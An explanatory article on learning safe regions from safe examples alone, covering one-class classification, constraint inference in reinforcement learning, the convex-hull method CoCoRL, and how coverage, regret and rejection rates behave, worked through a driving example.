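# Learning safe regions from safe examples alone, and the use of simulated unsafe examples

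## What is a safe set, and what can safe examples say about it?

Learning from safe examples means working out which behaviour is acceptable from acceptable examples alone. A factory has months of readings from a machine that ran well, a carmaker has recordings of uneventful trips, and a chatbot operator has a large file of ordinary requests. From such records, a learner (a program that fits a rule to data) must draw a boundary between what to allow and what to refuse. The problem arises in robotics, in constrained reinforcement learning, where a system maximises a reward within limits, and in the filters that screen text for language models. Anomaly detection researchers call it one-class classification.

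Each safe example is a point in the safe set, but the examples alone don't determine how far the set extends beyond them. Every method therefore adds an assumption, and the methods differ mostly in which assumption they make.

### Why the unsafe examples are missing

Sometimes unsafe examples are missing because they are expensive or dangerous to collect. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, a review of methods that learn a class from its own members, give the example of a machine monitored for faults. Measurements of normal running are easy to get, but most of the possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them or causing them on purpose could wreck the machine or injure its operators. Some methods avoid trial and error by working from a fixed dataset, but Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual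 Regularization*, object that the leading method of this kind still needs data from policies (rules for choosing an action in each situation) that may break the constraint. Collecting that data requires running those policies.

Unsafe events can also be very rare. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, or one death in about 91 million miles. Deaths are the extreme of unsafe driving, but other driving data are severely imbalanced too. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, write that common cases in safety-critical perception tasks often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the usual techniques for rebalancing data handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. As vehicles become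 safer, they also produce fewer safety-critical events to learn from.

Some unsafe behaviour does not exist yet. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust The Typical* that filters built from known attacks on language models lag behind attackers, who only need to find a new kind of prompt. Ganguly and colleagues trained their own filter on about 40,000 ordinary prompts and no harmful ones. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) trace the older worry behind this to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who remarked in 1984 that one can reasonably discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants. "Everything unsafe" is a class like non-elephants, so even a large collection of unsafe examples might represent it badly.

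### A driving example

For a given driving policy, let x be the seconds per trip that the car spends too close to another car, and y the seconds per trip that it spends above the speed limit, both averaged over many trips. Neither can be negative. Suppose that the true rule, unknown to the learner, is x + y ≤ 10.

The safe set is all behaviour that satisfies the true constraints. Here it is a triangle of area 50 with corners at (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10). The learner has four demonstrations, at (0,0), (8,0), (0,8) and (5,5). Each is a recorded example of a driver pursuing their own ends within the rule. The driver at (8,0) follows closely but never speeds. The driver at (5,5) does some of both, up to the limit the rule allows. All four demonstrations are safe, so this is safe-only data.

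The estimated safe set is the region the learner treats as safe. It is conservative if it lies inside the true safe set. For example, suppose a cautious engineer ignores the demonstrations and allows up to 5 seconds of each. The resulting square is conservative because no point in it has a total above 10. But it also excludes many safe policies, and each of these exclusions is called a false rejection. One example is the policy (8,1), which is safe because its total is 9.

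Coverage is the share of truly safe behaviour that the estimated safe set accepts, measured either by volume or by probability. By volume, which in two dimensions is area, the square covers 25 of 50 units, or 50%. Coverage by probability depends on which policies occur in practice. If nine in ten of the safe ones are gentle enough to fall inside the square, it is 90%. Because the two figures can differ widely, a coverage figure means little unless the measure is stated.

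Suppose the engineer relaxes both limits to 8 seconds. The new square contains 46 of the 50 safe units, so coverage by volume rises to 92%. But it also contains unsafe policies such as (7,7), which has a total of 14. Treating an unsafe policy as safe is a false acceptance. Unsafe policies make up 18 of the square's 64 units of area, so the square is no longer conservative.

### Why the safe set might have flat sides

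A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The safe triangle is convex, but a horseshoe is not. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. If you hammered a nail into a board at each point and stretched a rubber band around all the nails, the band would trace the hull. A polytope is a bounded region defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and a facet is one of its flat sides. A brick is a polytope with six facets. The safe triangle has three facets, given by x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 10, and the learner is missing only the last inequality.

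Flat sides are not just a convenience of the example. They follow from a standard model of decisions under limits, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An agent moves through states by taking actions, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can while its expected total costs stay under fixed limits. A courier who maximises deliveries while averaging at most ten seconds of speeding per trip faces a problem of this kind. In the notation of Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, a policy π is safe if, for every cost c_j with limit ξ_j,

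J_j(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_j(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ ξ_j

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at time t, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

Lindner and colleagues then describe each policy by its feature expectations f(π), the expected discounted totals of chosen measured quantities when the agent follows the policy. They assume that each cost is a weighted sum of those quantities, with weights φ_j. The condition above turns into φ_j · f(π) ≤ ξ_j, which is a linear inequality, so each cost limit contributes at most one flat side. In the driving example the feature expectations are (x, y), the weights are (1, 1) and the limit is 10. (A trip is finite, so the example can do without the discount.)

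Safety in this sense depends on averages. A policy that tailgates for 20 seconds on half its trips and not at all on the rest has an average of (10,0), so it counts as safe. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the constraint must hold at every moment with probability one. Limiting the average may be good enough for tailgating, but it isn't for hitting pedestrians, unless the limit is zero.

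### What safe examples leave open

Return to the four demonstrations and forget the true rule. Which regions fit the data? The true triangle does. So does the 8-by-8 square, false acceptances and all. So do the four points on their own, with an area of zero, and so does the whole quadrant, which permits any amount of tailgating and speeding. Any region that contains all the safe examples fits them perfectly. (The engineer's 5-by-5 square does not, as it happens, because it leaves out two of the demonstrations.)

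Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible unsafe sets on a 5 by 5 grid where each cell is either safe or unsafe. There are 2^25 of them, about 33.6 million. One safe path across the grid leaves 262,144, two leave 4,096, and three leave 1,024. Four leave 256, because eight cells are still unvisited. One of the 256 is the empty set, in which every cell is safe, and no further safe path could eliminate it.

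Ben-David and colleagues use two standard terms from learning theory. The version space is the collection of all candidate regions that contain the examples, and the closure is the part that those regions all share. If the true safe set is among the candidates, the closure must lie inside it, and no larger region is guaranteed to. But if every conceivable region is a candidate, the closure is just the examples themselves, so a learner that makes no assumptions can safely repeat only what it has already seen.

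Testing on held-back safe examples does not solve this problem either. The fraction of them that the estimated safe set excludes is a sound estimate of the false rejection rate for behaviour of that kind. But a learner that accepts everything would score perfectly on this test, and as Khan and Madden explain, false acceptance cannot be estimated without examples from the other class.

### Three kinds of assumption

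A learner can narrow the choice by assuming a shape for the safe set and taking the smallest region of that shape that contains the data, if one exists. This works for families of shapes in which the overlap of two members is also a member, and *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) gives rectangles and polytopes as examples. The region is guaranteed to be safe only if the safe set has the assumed shape. Assuming separate limits on x and y gives the 8-by-8 square, which includes (7,7), while assuming convexity gives the hull of the four demonstrations, which stays inside the triangle.

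Even a correct and very strong assumption about shape may leave a lot undecided. Suppose the learner knows that the boundary is a single straight line. Ben-David and colleagues restate a theorem that learning from positive examples is possible only if the overlaps of finitely many candidates form a family with finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a largest number of points that members of the family can split in every possible way. Overlaps of half-planes are polygons with any number of sides, so their VC dimension is infinite. No number of safe examples therefore guarantees a good approximation to the line for every possible distribution of the data. The hull remains conservative, but it may still leave out much of the safe set's probability.

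Another assumption is that the demonstrator is competent. If a capable driver takes a longer route, the shorter one may be forbidden. Chou and colleagues use a strict version of this idea, in which any better route than an optimal demonstration must break an unknown constraint if it meets the known ones. On their grid, this reduces the 256 candidates to 3. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a softer version in which the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its reward, so bad routes are unlikely but still possible.

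Both versions depend on knowing what the demonstrator wanted, which is a weakness. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, and that methods usually respond by treating the reward as known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that fits. If tailgating saves time and we assume the driver at (8,0) cares only about time, we would conclude that the limit on x is 8. The limit is actually 10, and the driver just didn't like getting any closer.

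The remaining option is to assume that anything far from the data is unsafe. Ganguly and colleagues apply this to text with a filter that represents prompts as points in a space of meanings, learns where typical safe prompts lie, and flags any that deviate. This approach doesn't require knowing the demonstrator's aims or the exact shape of the safe set, so it is appealing when nobody can write down the rule. But a point's distance from the data doesn't determine whether it is safe. In the driving example, (5.1, 5.1) is unsafe and lies about 0.14 from a demonstration, while (10, 0) is safe and lies 2 from the nearest one, so any distance cut-off that flags the first also flags the second. Ganguly and colleagues claim that hostile prompts must deviate from natural language to work, but that claim needs to be tested experimentally.

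### Simulated unsafe examples

A learner that has no unsafe examples can generate them. A simulated unsafe example is one generated by sampling, perturbation, simulation or a generative model and labelled unsafe, without having been observed in real use. A real unsafe example is a case of unsafe behaviour observed in the setting where the system operates, such as a logged collision.

Where a simulated example lies and how it comes to be labelled unsafe are separate questions. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots, generates its examples by simulating random control inputs. It labels a simulated trajectory unsafe if it has a lower cost than the demonstration, because an optimal demonstrator would have taken that trajectory if it were safe. The label therefore rests on the competence assumption rather than on an observed failure, and it is unreliable when that assumption is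 false.

Whether a simulated example is labelled correctly and whether it helps locate the boundary are separate questions. An example at (20,20) labelled unsafe is correct, but it is too far out to help much in locating the boundary. One at (6,6) with the same label is both correct and useful, because it lies just beyond the true limit. Moving the demonstration at (8,0) outwards by one second gives (9,0), which might be labelled unsafe because it goes beyond anything a demonstrator did. That point is well placed to help locate the boundary, but the label is false. A learner that relies on it will reject (9,0) and probably its safe neighbours as well, and the safe-only data cannot reveal the mistake, because no demonstration lies beyond 8 on that axis.

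## How does the convex hull of safe demonstrations become a guaranteed safe set?

In the driving example, the convex hull of the four demonstrations lies inside the true triangle. The convex hull of any number of safe demonstrations lies inside the true safe set, as long as every true limit is linear in the measured quantities. Lindner and colleagues used this fact to build a method called Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL, AISTATS 2024).

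CoCoRL starts from demonstrations by several safe policies, which may have quite different goals. The learner doesn't know their rewards, the costs, the limits or how many limits there are, and it needs no model of how the environment reacts to actions. But it has to know the features, which are the measured quantities that make up the costs. In the driving example, it knows that x and y matter, but not that they count equally or that the limit is 10.

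### Why every policy in the hull is safe

The driver at (8,0) tailgates, and the driver at (0,8) speeds. A third driver could toss a coin before each trip and copy one of them for the whole trip, averaging 4 seconds of tailgating and 4 of speeding. This driver's average cost is halfway between the costs of the other two, so if neither of those exceeds the limit, the average can't either.

The general proof is equally short. Let π_1, …, π_k be the demonstrators' policies. A policy π lies in the hull if its feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs:

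f(π) = Σ_i λ_i f(π_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i λ_i = 1

Now take any true cost, with weights φ_j and limit ξ_j. Then

φ_j · f(π) = Σ_i λ_i (φ_j · f(π_i)) ≤ Σ_i λ_i ξ_j = ξ_j

The inequality holds because each demonstrator respects the limit. The argument applies to every cost, whatever its weights, so the learner doesn't need to know them. The demonstrators don't need to be skilled either. A driver who takes unnecessary detours still contributes a valid point, as long as the detours are safe.

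The mixture has to choose one policy at the start of each trip and follow it to the end, though. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy itself. The occupancy measure records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. On a two-lane road where changing lanes halfway means hitting a post, a driver who always keeps left and one who always keeps right are both safe. A policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose a lane is just as safe, but one that tosses again halfway hits the post on half its trips.

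### From facets to an inferred CMDP

The hull in the driving example has corners at (0,0), (8,0), (5,5) and (0,8), and its area is 40, against 50 for the true triangle. Two of its facets are x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, which hold for every policy anyway. The other two are

5x + 3y ≤ 40

3x + 5y ≤ 40

Adding these two inferred limits gives 8x + 8y ≤ 80, and dividing by 8 gives the true limit, x + y ≤ 10. Any policy that obeys both inferred limits therefore obeys the true one, even though the learner never finds out what it is.

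CoCoRL treats each facet as a cost limit. Under 5x + 3y ≤ 40, each second of tailgating adds 5 to the cost, each second of speeding adds 3, and the expected total may not exceed 40. The facets and a reward together form an inferred CMDP, which a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm can solve. An engineer can replace the reward for a new task and keep the facets.

Optimising within the estimated safe set instead of the true one can lose reward, and this loss is called policy regret. Suppose the reward is x, perhaps because following closely saves fuel. The best safe policy is (10,0), but the best one in the hull is (8,0), so the regret is 2. If the reward is x + y, the regret is zero, because the driver at (5,5) reaches 10 and no safe policy does better. The regret depends on whether anyone has demonstrated the extreme behaviour that the new task rewards.

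### Why no larger region comes with a guarantee

The safe policy (8,1) lies outside the hull, since 5 × 8 + 3 × 1 = 43, which exceeds the hull's maximum of 40. The learner cannot guarantee that (8,1) is safe, because the four demonstrations would look the same if the true rule were 5x + 3y ≤ 40, which (8,1) violates. The same argument applies to any point outside any convex hull, because some flat boundary separates the point from the hull, and that boundary could be a true limit. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the hull is the largest set that a learner can guarantee to be safe without further assumptions.

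Knowing that only one limit is missing wouldn't help, because 5x + 3y ≤ 40 excludes (8,1) by itself. Knowing that each demonstrator was optimal for some unknown reward wouldn't help much either. As *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, every policy is optimal under a constant reward, so optimality for an unspecified reward rules nothing out. But if the demonstrators have sufficiently different goals and come close to the best that the limits allow, the hull grows towards the true safe set as demonstrations accumulate, and the regret shrinks to zero.

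### Computing the hull

CoCoRL finds the facets with Quickhull, a standard algorithm from the 1990s. Quickhull begins with a simple shape whose corners are data points, such as the triangle (0,0), (8,0), (0,8). It then looks for points outside a facet. The demonstration at (5,5) lies outside the facet on the line x + y = 8, so the algorithm deletes that facet and joins its two ends to (5,5). No points remain outside, so it stops.

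This is easy in two dimensions, but the number of facets grows quickly with the number of features. The hull of 200 points has at most 200 sides in two dimensions, but it can have 19,700 facets in four dimensions and about 2.3 billion in ten. Each facet becomes a cost limit, so an inferred CMDP with billions of them would be unusable. CoCoRL can build the hull greedily, adding the demonstration furthest outside the current hull at each step, and stop early. The hull of some of the points always lies inside the hull of all of them, so stopping early can make the set smaller but not unsafe. A learner that stopped before reaching (5,5) would have kept the triangle with x + y ≤ 8.

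Sometimes the demonstrations lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. If no demonstrator ever speeds, for example, all the points lie on the line y = 0, so the hull has no area and Quickhull has no triangle to start from. CoCoRL then computes the hull within the line and requires policies to stay on it. This is safe but strict, because the learner forbids even a tenth of a second of speeding when no demonstration shows that any speeding is tolerated.

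### Why inferring a reward can be unsafe

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal, and then looks for a policy that maximises this reward. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether ordinary reward inference could produce a reward that suitably penalises unsafe behaviour. This would be useful partly because learning constraints explicitly usually means solving three nested optimisation problems.

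Lindner and colleagues show that, for some problems, every reward the learner could infer has an unsafe optimal policy. Suppose a courier has two routes, one with 20 seconds of tailgating and the other with 20 seconds of speeding, and each behaviour is limited to an average of 10 seconds per trip. The only safe policy is to take each route half the time. But a problem with a reward and no limits always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. So whatever reward the learner infers, it will be optimal to always take the same route, which breaks one of the limits.

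Penalties fail in a similar way in the driving example. Suppose the car could physically reach any combination of x and y from 0 to 20, and the reward is x + y minus a penalty of p for each second of either, so the net reward is (1 − p)(x + y). The best policy is (20,20) if p is below 1 and (0,0) if p is above 1, and all policies tie at p = 1. No value of p makes a total of 10 better than every other total, because a linear penalty has no threshold to act as a limit.

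This is compatible with a well-known result, cited by Liu and colleagues, that the penalised form of a constrained problem has no duality gap. That means the right penalty recovers the best reward achievable within the limits. At p = 1, the penalised reward is x + y − (x + y − 10) = 10, which is the correct value. But it is also 10 at (20,20), so the penalty gives the correct value without identifying the safe policies.

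The problem gets worse when the penalty is transferred to a new task. A penalty of 1.5 per second deters a driver who gains 1 per second. If the driver gains 2 per second in the new task, the same penalty leaves a net gain of 0.5 and the car goes to (20,20). A limit of 10 seconds would have carried over unchanged. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that a learner can pick up safety implicitly from a reward that penalises unsafe behaviour, but explicit constraints are essential for the learned reward to transfer efficiently to new tasks.

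### Gridworlds and a driving simulator

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL in gridworlds, where an agent moves between cells on a 10-by-10 grid. They ran each experiment with 100 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). They applied the learned constraints in three settings: the original task and environment, a new task in the original environment, and a new task in a new environment. CoCoRL's constraints transferred safely to new tasks and environments, while the alternatives based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

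Gridworlds are an easy test. The occupancy measure of a 100-cell world has only a few hundred entries, and the reward and the limits are linear in it, so linear programming can find the best policy exactly. The demonstrators are also programs that respect the limits by construction. The experiments check whether the theory holds when implemented, and whether the competing methods fail even in environments that weren't designed as counterexamples. The results favour CoCoRL on both counts.

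The driving simulator is closer to a real use, with several constraints and other cars on the road. CoCoRL drove safely in it, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. The experiment had only 5 seeds, and a method that fails in 45% of runs would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty.

With few demonstrations, the hull may be so small that the search finds no driving policy inside it. CoCoRL then switches to a fallback controller that stands still, so a good safety record with few demonstrations doesn't mean that the learner has learned to drive safely. Standing still can also be dangerous, for example on a motorway. It is guaranteed to be safe only if some mixture of the demonstrations has the same feature expectations, as in the driving example, where standing still is itself a demonstration, at (0,0).

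Other methods have produced the same behaviour unintentionally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes an agent that learns a safe set from camera images. After 50 demonstrations the estimated safe set was practically empty, so the agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it started. That version of the method needed at least 125 demonstrations for the agent to reach its goal.

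### What the method adds to copying the best demonstrator

A linear reward over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners of the hull are demonstrations. So if the environment hasn't changed and the reward is linear in the features, solving the inferred CMDP amounts to scoring the demonstrations under that reward and copying the best one, even for a new task. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence when they discuss imitation as a baseline. In this setting, the facets, Quickhull and the constrained optimiser are unnecessary.

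The facets become useful when the environment changes. Suppose the car moves to a crowded city where traffic forces at least 2 seconds of tailgating per trip, and the reward is y, because speeding gets it there sooner. No policy can reach (0,8) any more, and copying the habits of the driver who demonstrated it might give (3,8) in the heavier traffic, an unsafe total of 11. The inferred CMDP still works, because its limit 3x + 5y ≤ 40 allows y = 6.8 when x = 2. The resulting policy (2, 6.8) is safe, with a total of 8.8, even though no demonstrator drove that way. The best original demonstration that is still reachable has y = 5.

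This works only if the same rule applies in the new setting. If the true limit also drops from 10 to 8 in the crowded city, then (2, 6.8) is unsafe, and the learner could not have known this from the old demonstrations. Liu and colleagues give the realistic example of highway merging, where the distance cars should keep depends on the weather, the speed and the traffic.

The facets also matter when the reward depends on features that the hull leaves out. In the driving simulator, Lindner and colleagues built the hull on just four features, all of which measure bad events. Progress towards the destination isn't among them, so two policies at the same point of the hull can differ a lot in how fast they arrive, and the optimiser has to search for the faster ones. But leaving features out of the hull is safe only if they don't affect safety.

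### When the features are estimates

The safety proof uses exact feature expectations, and in practice a learner only has averages over a finite number of trips. Lindner and colleagues address this in their Theorem 5. Let d be the number of features, n the number of costs and k the number of demonstrators. If the learner averages at least

d · log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

trajectories for each demonstrator, then with probability at least 1 − δ, policies in the estimated hull exceed the true limits by at most ε. With 5 features, 3 costs, 200 demonstrators, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this comes to about 23,500 trajectories per demonstrator, or 4.7 million in all.

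That figure is probably too low. The proof relies on McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality uses the squares of the ranges over which the individual terms can vary, but the lemma behind the theorem omits the squaring. If each cost lies between 0 and 1 at every step, a discounted total can be anywhere from 0 to 10, and the standard calculation gives 10² × log(12,000) / (2 × 0.1²), or about 47,000 trajectories, which would be impractical to collect from each of 200 drivers. However, ε = 0.1 is a strict tolerance for a total that can reach 10, and allowing an excess of 1 would reduce the requirement to about 470.

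The errors also tend to enlarge the hull, which is the dangerous direction, because the outermost points determine the hull and a point is more likely to be outermost if its estimate lands too far out. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe a more cautious construction, the guaranteed hull. It keeps only those points that would lie in the hull wherever the true feature expectations fall within their margins of error. If every demonstration may be off by the same distance in any direction, each facet moves inwards by that distance. In the driving example, a margin of half a second reduces the area from 40 to about 27.4.

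For some kinds of harm, even a small excess is unacceptable. Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard if its limit is the lowest possible cost, usually zero. In principle, the hull handles hard constraints well. If crashes are one of the features and no demonstrator ever crashes, then every policy in the hull has an expected crash count of zero, so it never crashes. But a finite record can't establish that a demonstrator never crashes. A driver with no crashes in 23,500 trips could still have a crash rate as high as one in 7,800 trips, at the 95% confidence level.

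### When the features are wrong

Suppose the true rules also forbid running red lights, but the learner measures only x and y. None of the four demonstrators runs red lights. A learner told to minimise travel time could choose a policy at (4,4) that runs every red light, and that policy would still fall inside the hull. The proof fails because the measured features no longer determine the policy's cost. More demonstrations wouldn't help, since the learner wouldn't measure red-light running in those either.

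For an engineer, this is the hardest assumption to check.

The driving experiment avoided the difficulty because its designers had already decided which four kinds of bad event mattered, so the learner only had to work out how much of each was tolerable. A more cautious approach is to include every quantity that might matter, but each new feature adds a direction in which the hull can be too thin. For text, nobody can write down a full list of features, and the Safety Polytope, a related method for language models, takes its features from inside the model.

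The convex hull of visited positions can contain obstacles. If safe paths pass a pond on both sides, the hull includes the pond, and a learner that treated the hull as safe could drive into the pond. CoCoRL avoids this if the features record the time spent in each cell of a map. No demonstrator spends any time in the pond cells, so no policy in the hull does either. However, the learner also forbids every dry cell that no demonstrator visited.

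A compromise is to use convex hulls only locally. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) starts from successful runs, whose states are all safe, and failed runs, whose states may or may not be. For each state from a failed run, the method finds the known safe states within a certain radius and doesn't count the state as unsafe if it lies in their convex hull. This works as long as the safe set is convex within that radius, which is a much weaker assumption than convexity everywhere. The method would still miss an unsafe area smaller than the radius, such as a pond, if known safe states surrounded it.

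### One unsafe demonstration

Suppose we replace the driver at (5,5) with one at (9,6), whose total is 15, and someone mislabels this driver as safe. The hull grows from 40 to 60 units of area, of which about 14.3 are unsafe. Coverage by volume rises from 80% to about 91%, so the error would look like an improvement if we measured only how much safe behaviour the learner accepts.

The share of unsafe area, roughly a quarter, understates the danger because an optimiser doesn't choose policies from the hull at random. With a linear reward, it chooses a corner, and if the reward is x + y, that corner is (9,6), the mislabelled driver.

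Adding more safe drivers won't fix the hull. Putting (5,5) back changes nothing because it lies inside the new hull, and even ten thousand more safe drivers wouldn't remove the corner at (9,6). An unsafe trip does less harm than an unsafe policy because the learner averages over trips. If a driver has 99 trips with a total of 5 each and one with a total of 50, the average is 5.45, which is within the limit.

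The guarantee of Lindner and colleagues holds even if demonstrators perform badly, as long as they don't break the rules. If at most one demonstration is unsafe, a simple fix is to leave out each demonstration in turn, compute the hull of the rest, and accept only policies that lie in all of these hulls. The accepted policies are safe because at least one of the hulls is built only from safe demonstrations. With the four drivers here, however, the only policy left is the single point (4.8, 3.2). The method avoids discarding too much of the original hull only when several drivers have demonstrated behaviour near each corner.

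Researchers recognised the problem before CoCoRL. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* generates demonstrations by running trained agents and checking each trajectory against the true constraints. It normally keeps only the trajectories that pass, but it can also include ones that violate the constraints, so that experimenters can measure how much these harm a method's performance.

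Several newer methods still assume that the demonstrations are safe. Zhang and colleagues learn collision avoidance for a simulated quadcopter and a swimming robot from demonstrations that satisfy the constraints. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tries to judge the safety of states that no demonstrator visited, but it also starts from safe experts and requires observations of their rewards.

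*TraCeS* (2025) drops the assumption. Its learner receives one label, safe or unsafe, for each whole trajectory and estimates how much each step contributed to a violation. The product of the step values gives the probability that the trajectory has not yet broken the constraint. The method still worked in tests with noisy labels, so it can tolerate some mistakes like those that ruin a hull. But it learns from both safe and unsafe trajectories, and a learner with safe-only data has no unsafe ones.

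## How much of the true safe set does the hull miss?

In the driving example, the hull of the four demonstrations misses 20% of the true safe set by volume. Adding a fifth driver at (10,0), who tailgates for the full 10 seconds and never speeds, raises coverage from 80% to 90%.

How much the fifth driver helps depends on what we use the hull for. If the next task rewards x, the policy regret drops from 2 to 0, because the best safe policy is now in the hull. If it rewards y, the regret stays at 2, because the best policy in the hull is still (0,8). If we are worried that the system will refuse acceptable drivers, the relevant number is the probability that a new safe driver falls outside the hull.

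Missing volume, rejection probability and policy regret can differ so much that one is zero while another is as large as possible.

### Counting corners

The statistician Bradley Efron found a simple formula for the rejection probability in 1965. *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal support* (2013) derives it by leaving out one example at a time. Take n + 1 safe examples, set one aside, and build the hull of the other n. The example set aside falls outside that hull exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all n + 1. If the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the one set aside, so

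P(the hull of n examples rejects a new one) = E[V] / (n + 1)

where V is the number of corners of the hull of n + 1 examples. (If two examples coincide at a corner, neither lies outside the hull of the rest, so ties can only reduce the rejection rate.) *Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (2017) states the identity for any probability distribution. When the examples are spread evenly over the safe set, the rejection probability equals the expected share of volume that the hull misses, which is the form of the identity in *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021).

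Suppose every driver uses the full allowance of 10 seconds but divides it differently between tailgating and speeding. All the demonstrations then lie on the line x + y = 10. Their hull is a line segment with two ends, so the rejection probability is 2/(n + 1), or 2% after 99 drivers. But a segment has no area, so the hull misses 100% of the triangle's area.

A circle gives the opposite result. Suppose the true safe set is a disc and every demonstrator operates somewhere on its edge. Every demonstrator is then a corner of the hull, so V = n + 1 and the hull excludes every new demonstrator, however large n is. Yet the hull of 100 random points on the circle covers about 99.6% of the disc on average. The new demonstrators all land in the thin slivers between the hull and the edge. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses a similar picture to show that generalising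 can require going outside the hull even in two dimensions.

The identity also provides an estimate of the false rejection rate without holding any data back. If 1,000 demonstrations have a hull with 60 corners, a hull built from 999 of them would reject about 6% of new safe examples. In the driving example, all four demonstrations are corners, so the estimate is 100%. Adding (10,0) puts (8,0) in the middle of an edge, so four of the five demonstrations are corners and the estimate is 80%, even though coverage by area is 90%. Five drivers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the 80% is still a reason to doubt the 90% figure.

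### How fast the missing volume shrinks

The four demonstrations in the driving example are unusually informative because they all lie on the boundary of the safe set. If n points are drawn uniformly at random from a triangle, their hull misses an expected 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/(n + 1) of the area. With four random safe drivers, the hull would miss 83% of the area on average. With a hundred it would miss about 10%, and with a thousand about 1.5%.

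*Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets* (Brunel, 2017) surveys results for other shapes. Generally, the hull is likely to miss a point near the boundary if some flat cut through the point slices off a cap containing less than 1/n of the volume, since a cap that small probably contains none of the n examples. The volume that the hull misses is of the same order as the volume these caps cover together.

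For a smooth, curved body such as a ball, this gives the rate directly. A cap of height h has a base whose radius is proportional to √h, so in d dimensions its volume is proportional to h^((d+1)/2). Setting that equal to 1/n gives a missing layer with a thickness of order

n^(−2/(d+1))

and the missing volume shrinks at the same rate. In two dimensions, halving it takes about 2.8 times as much data. In ten dimensions it takes about 45 times as much. The constant in front also grows roughly like d^d for a ball, and balls and their stretched versions (ellipsoids) are the worst case among convex bodies.

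For a fixed polytope, the missing share eventually shrinks much faster, like (ln n)^(d−1)/n. This helps with constrained Markov decision processes, where finitely many linear limits define the safe set. But in ten dimensions, (ln n)^9/n rises until n reaches about 8,100. The missing share can't grow as demonstrations accumulate, so the formula only describes samples much larger than that.

Brunel reports that no method improves on the hull's rate across all convex bodies. A learner that knows the safe set is a polytope with at most r corners can instead choose the smallest such polytope that contains the data. The error is then at most of order r ln n/n, without the power of d − 1 on the logarithm. But this estimate, unlike the hull, can extend outside the true set. In the driving example, the smallest triangle containing the four demonstrations happens to be the true one. If we move the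 driver at (5,5) to (6,4), which is just as safe, the smallest triangle has corners at (0,0), (12,0) and (0,8), and it accepts 12 seconds of tailgating.

### Why a box needs less data

The argument of leaving out one example at a time also works for shapes other than hulls. An example falls outside the region estimated from the others only if removing it changes the estimate, so the chance that a new example falls outside depends on how many examples would change the estimate if removed. *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* (2017) proves a general inequality of this kind.

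A learner that records the lowest and highest value of each feature gets the smallest axis-aligned box around the data. With d features and n examples, at most 2d of the examples are needed to determine the box, so it rejects a new safe example with probability at most 2d/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. With ten features and 1,000 examples, that is at most 2%. Even on the circle, where the hull rejects every new demonstrator, a box built from 99 demonstrators rejects at most 4% of new ones.

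The drawback, already seen with the 8-by-8 square, is that the box is conservative only if the true safe set is also a box. The speed comes from assuming that the features don't trade off against each other.

The true rules are sometimes separate limits on each feature. In the driving simulator that Lindner and colleagues used to test CoCoRL, they were limits on speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. A learner designed for separate limits could have set each one at the highest value of that feature among the demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations, these limits would reject at most 4/201, or about 2%, of new safe drivers from the same population. CoCoRL does not assume separate limits, so it also has to allow for rules that combine the four features.

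### Hulls in high dimension

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that on any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull of the existing ones. By Efron's identity, this is equivalent to almost every sample being a corner of the hull.

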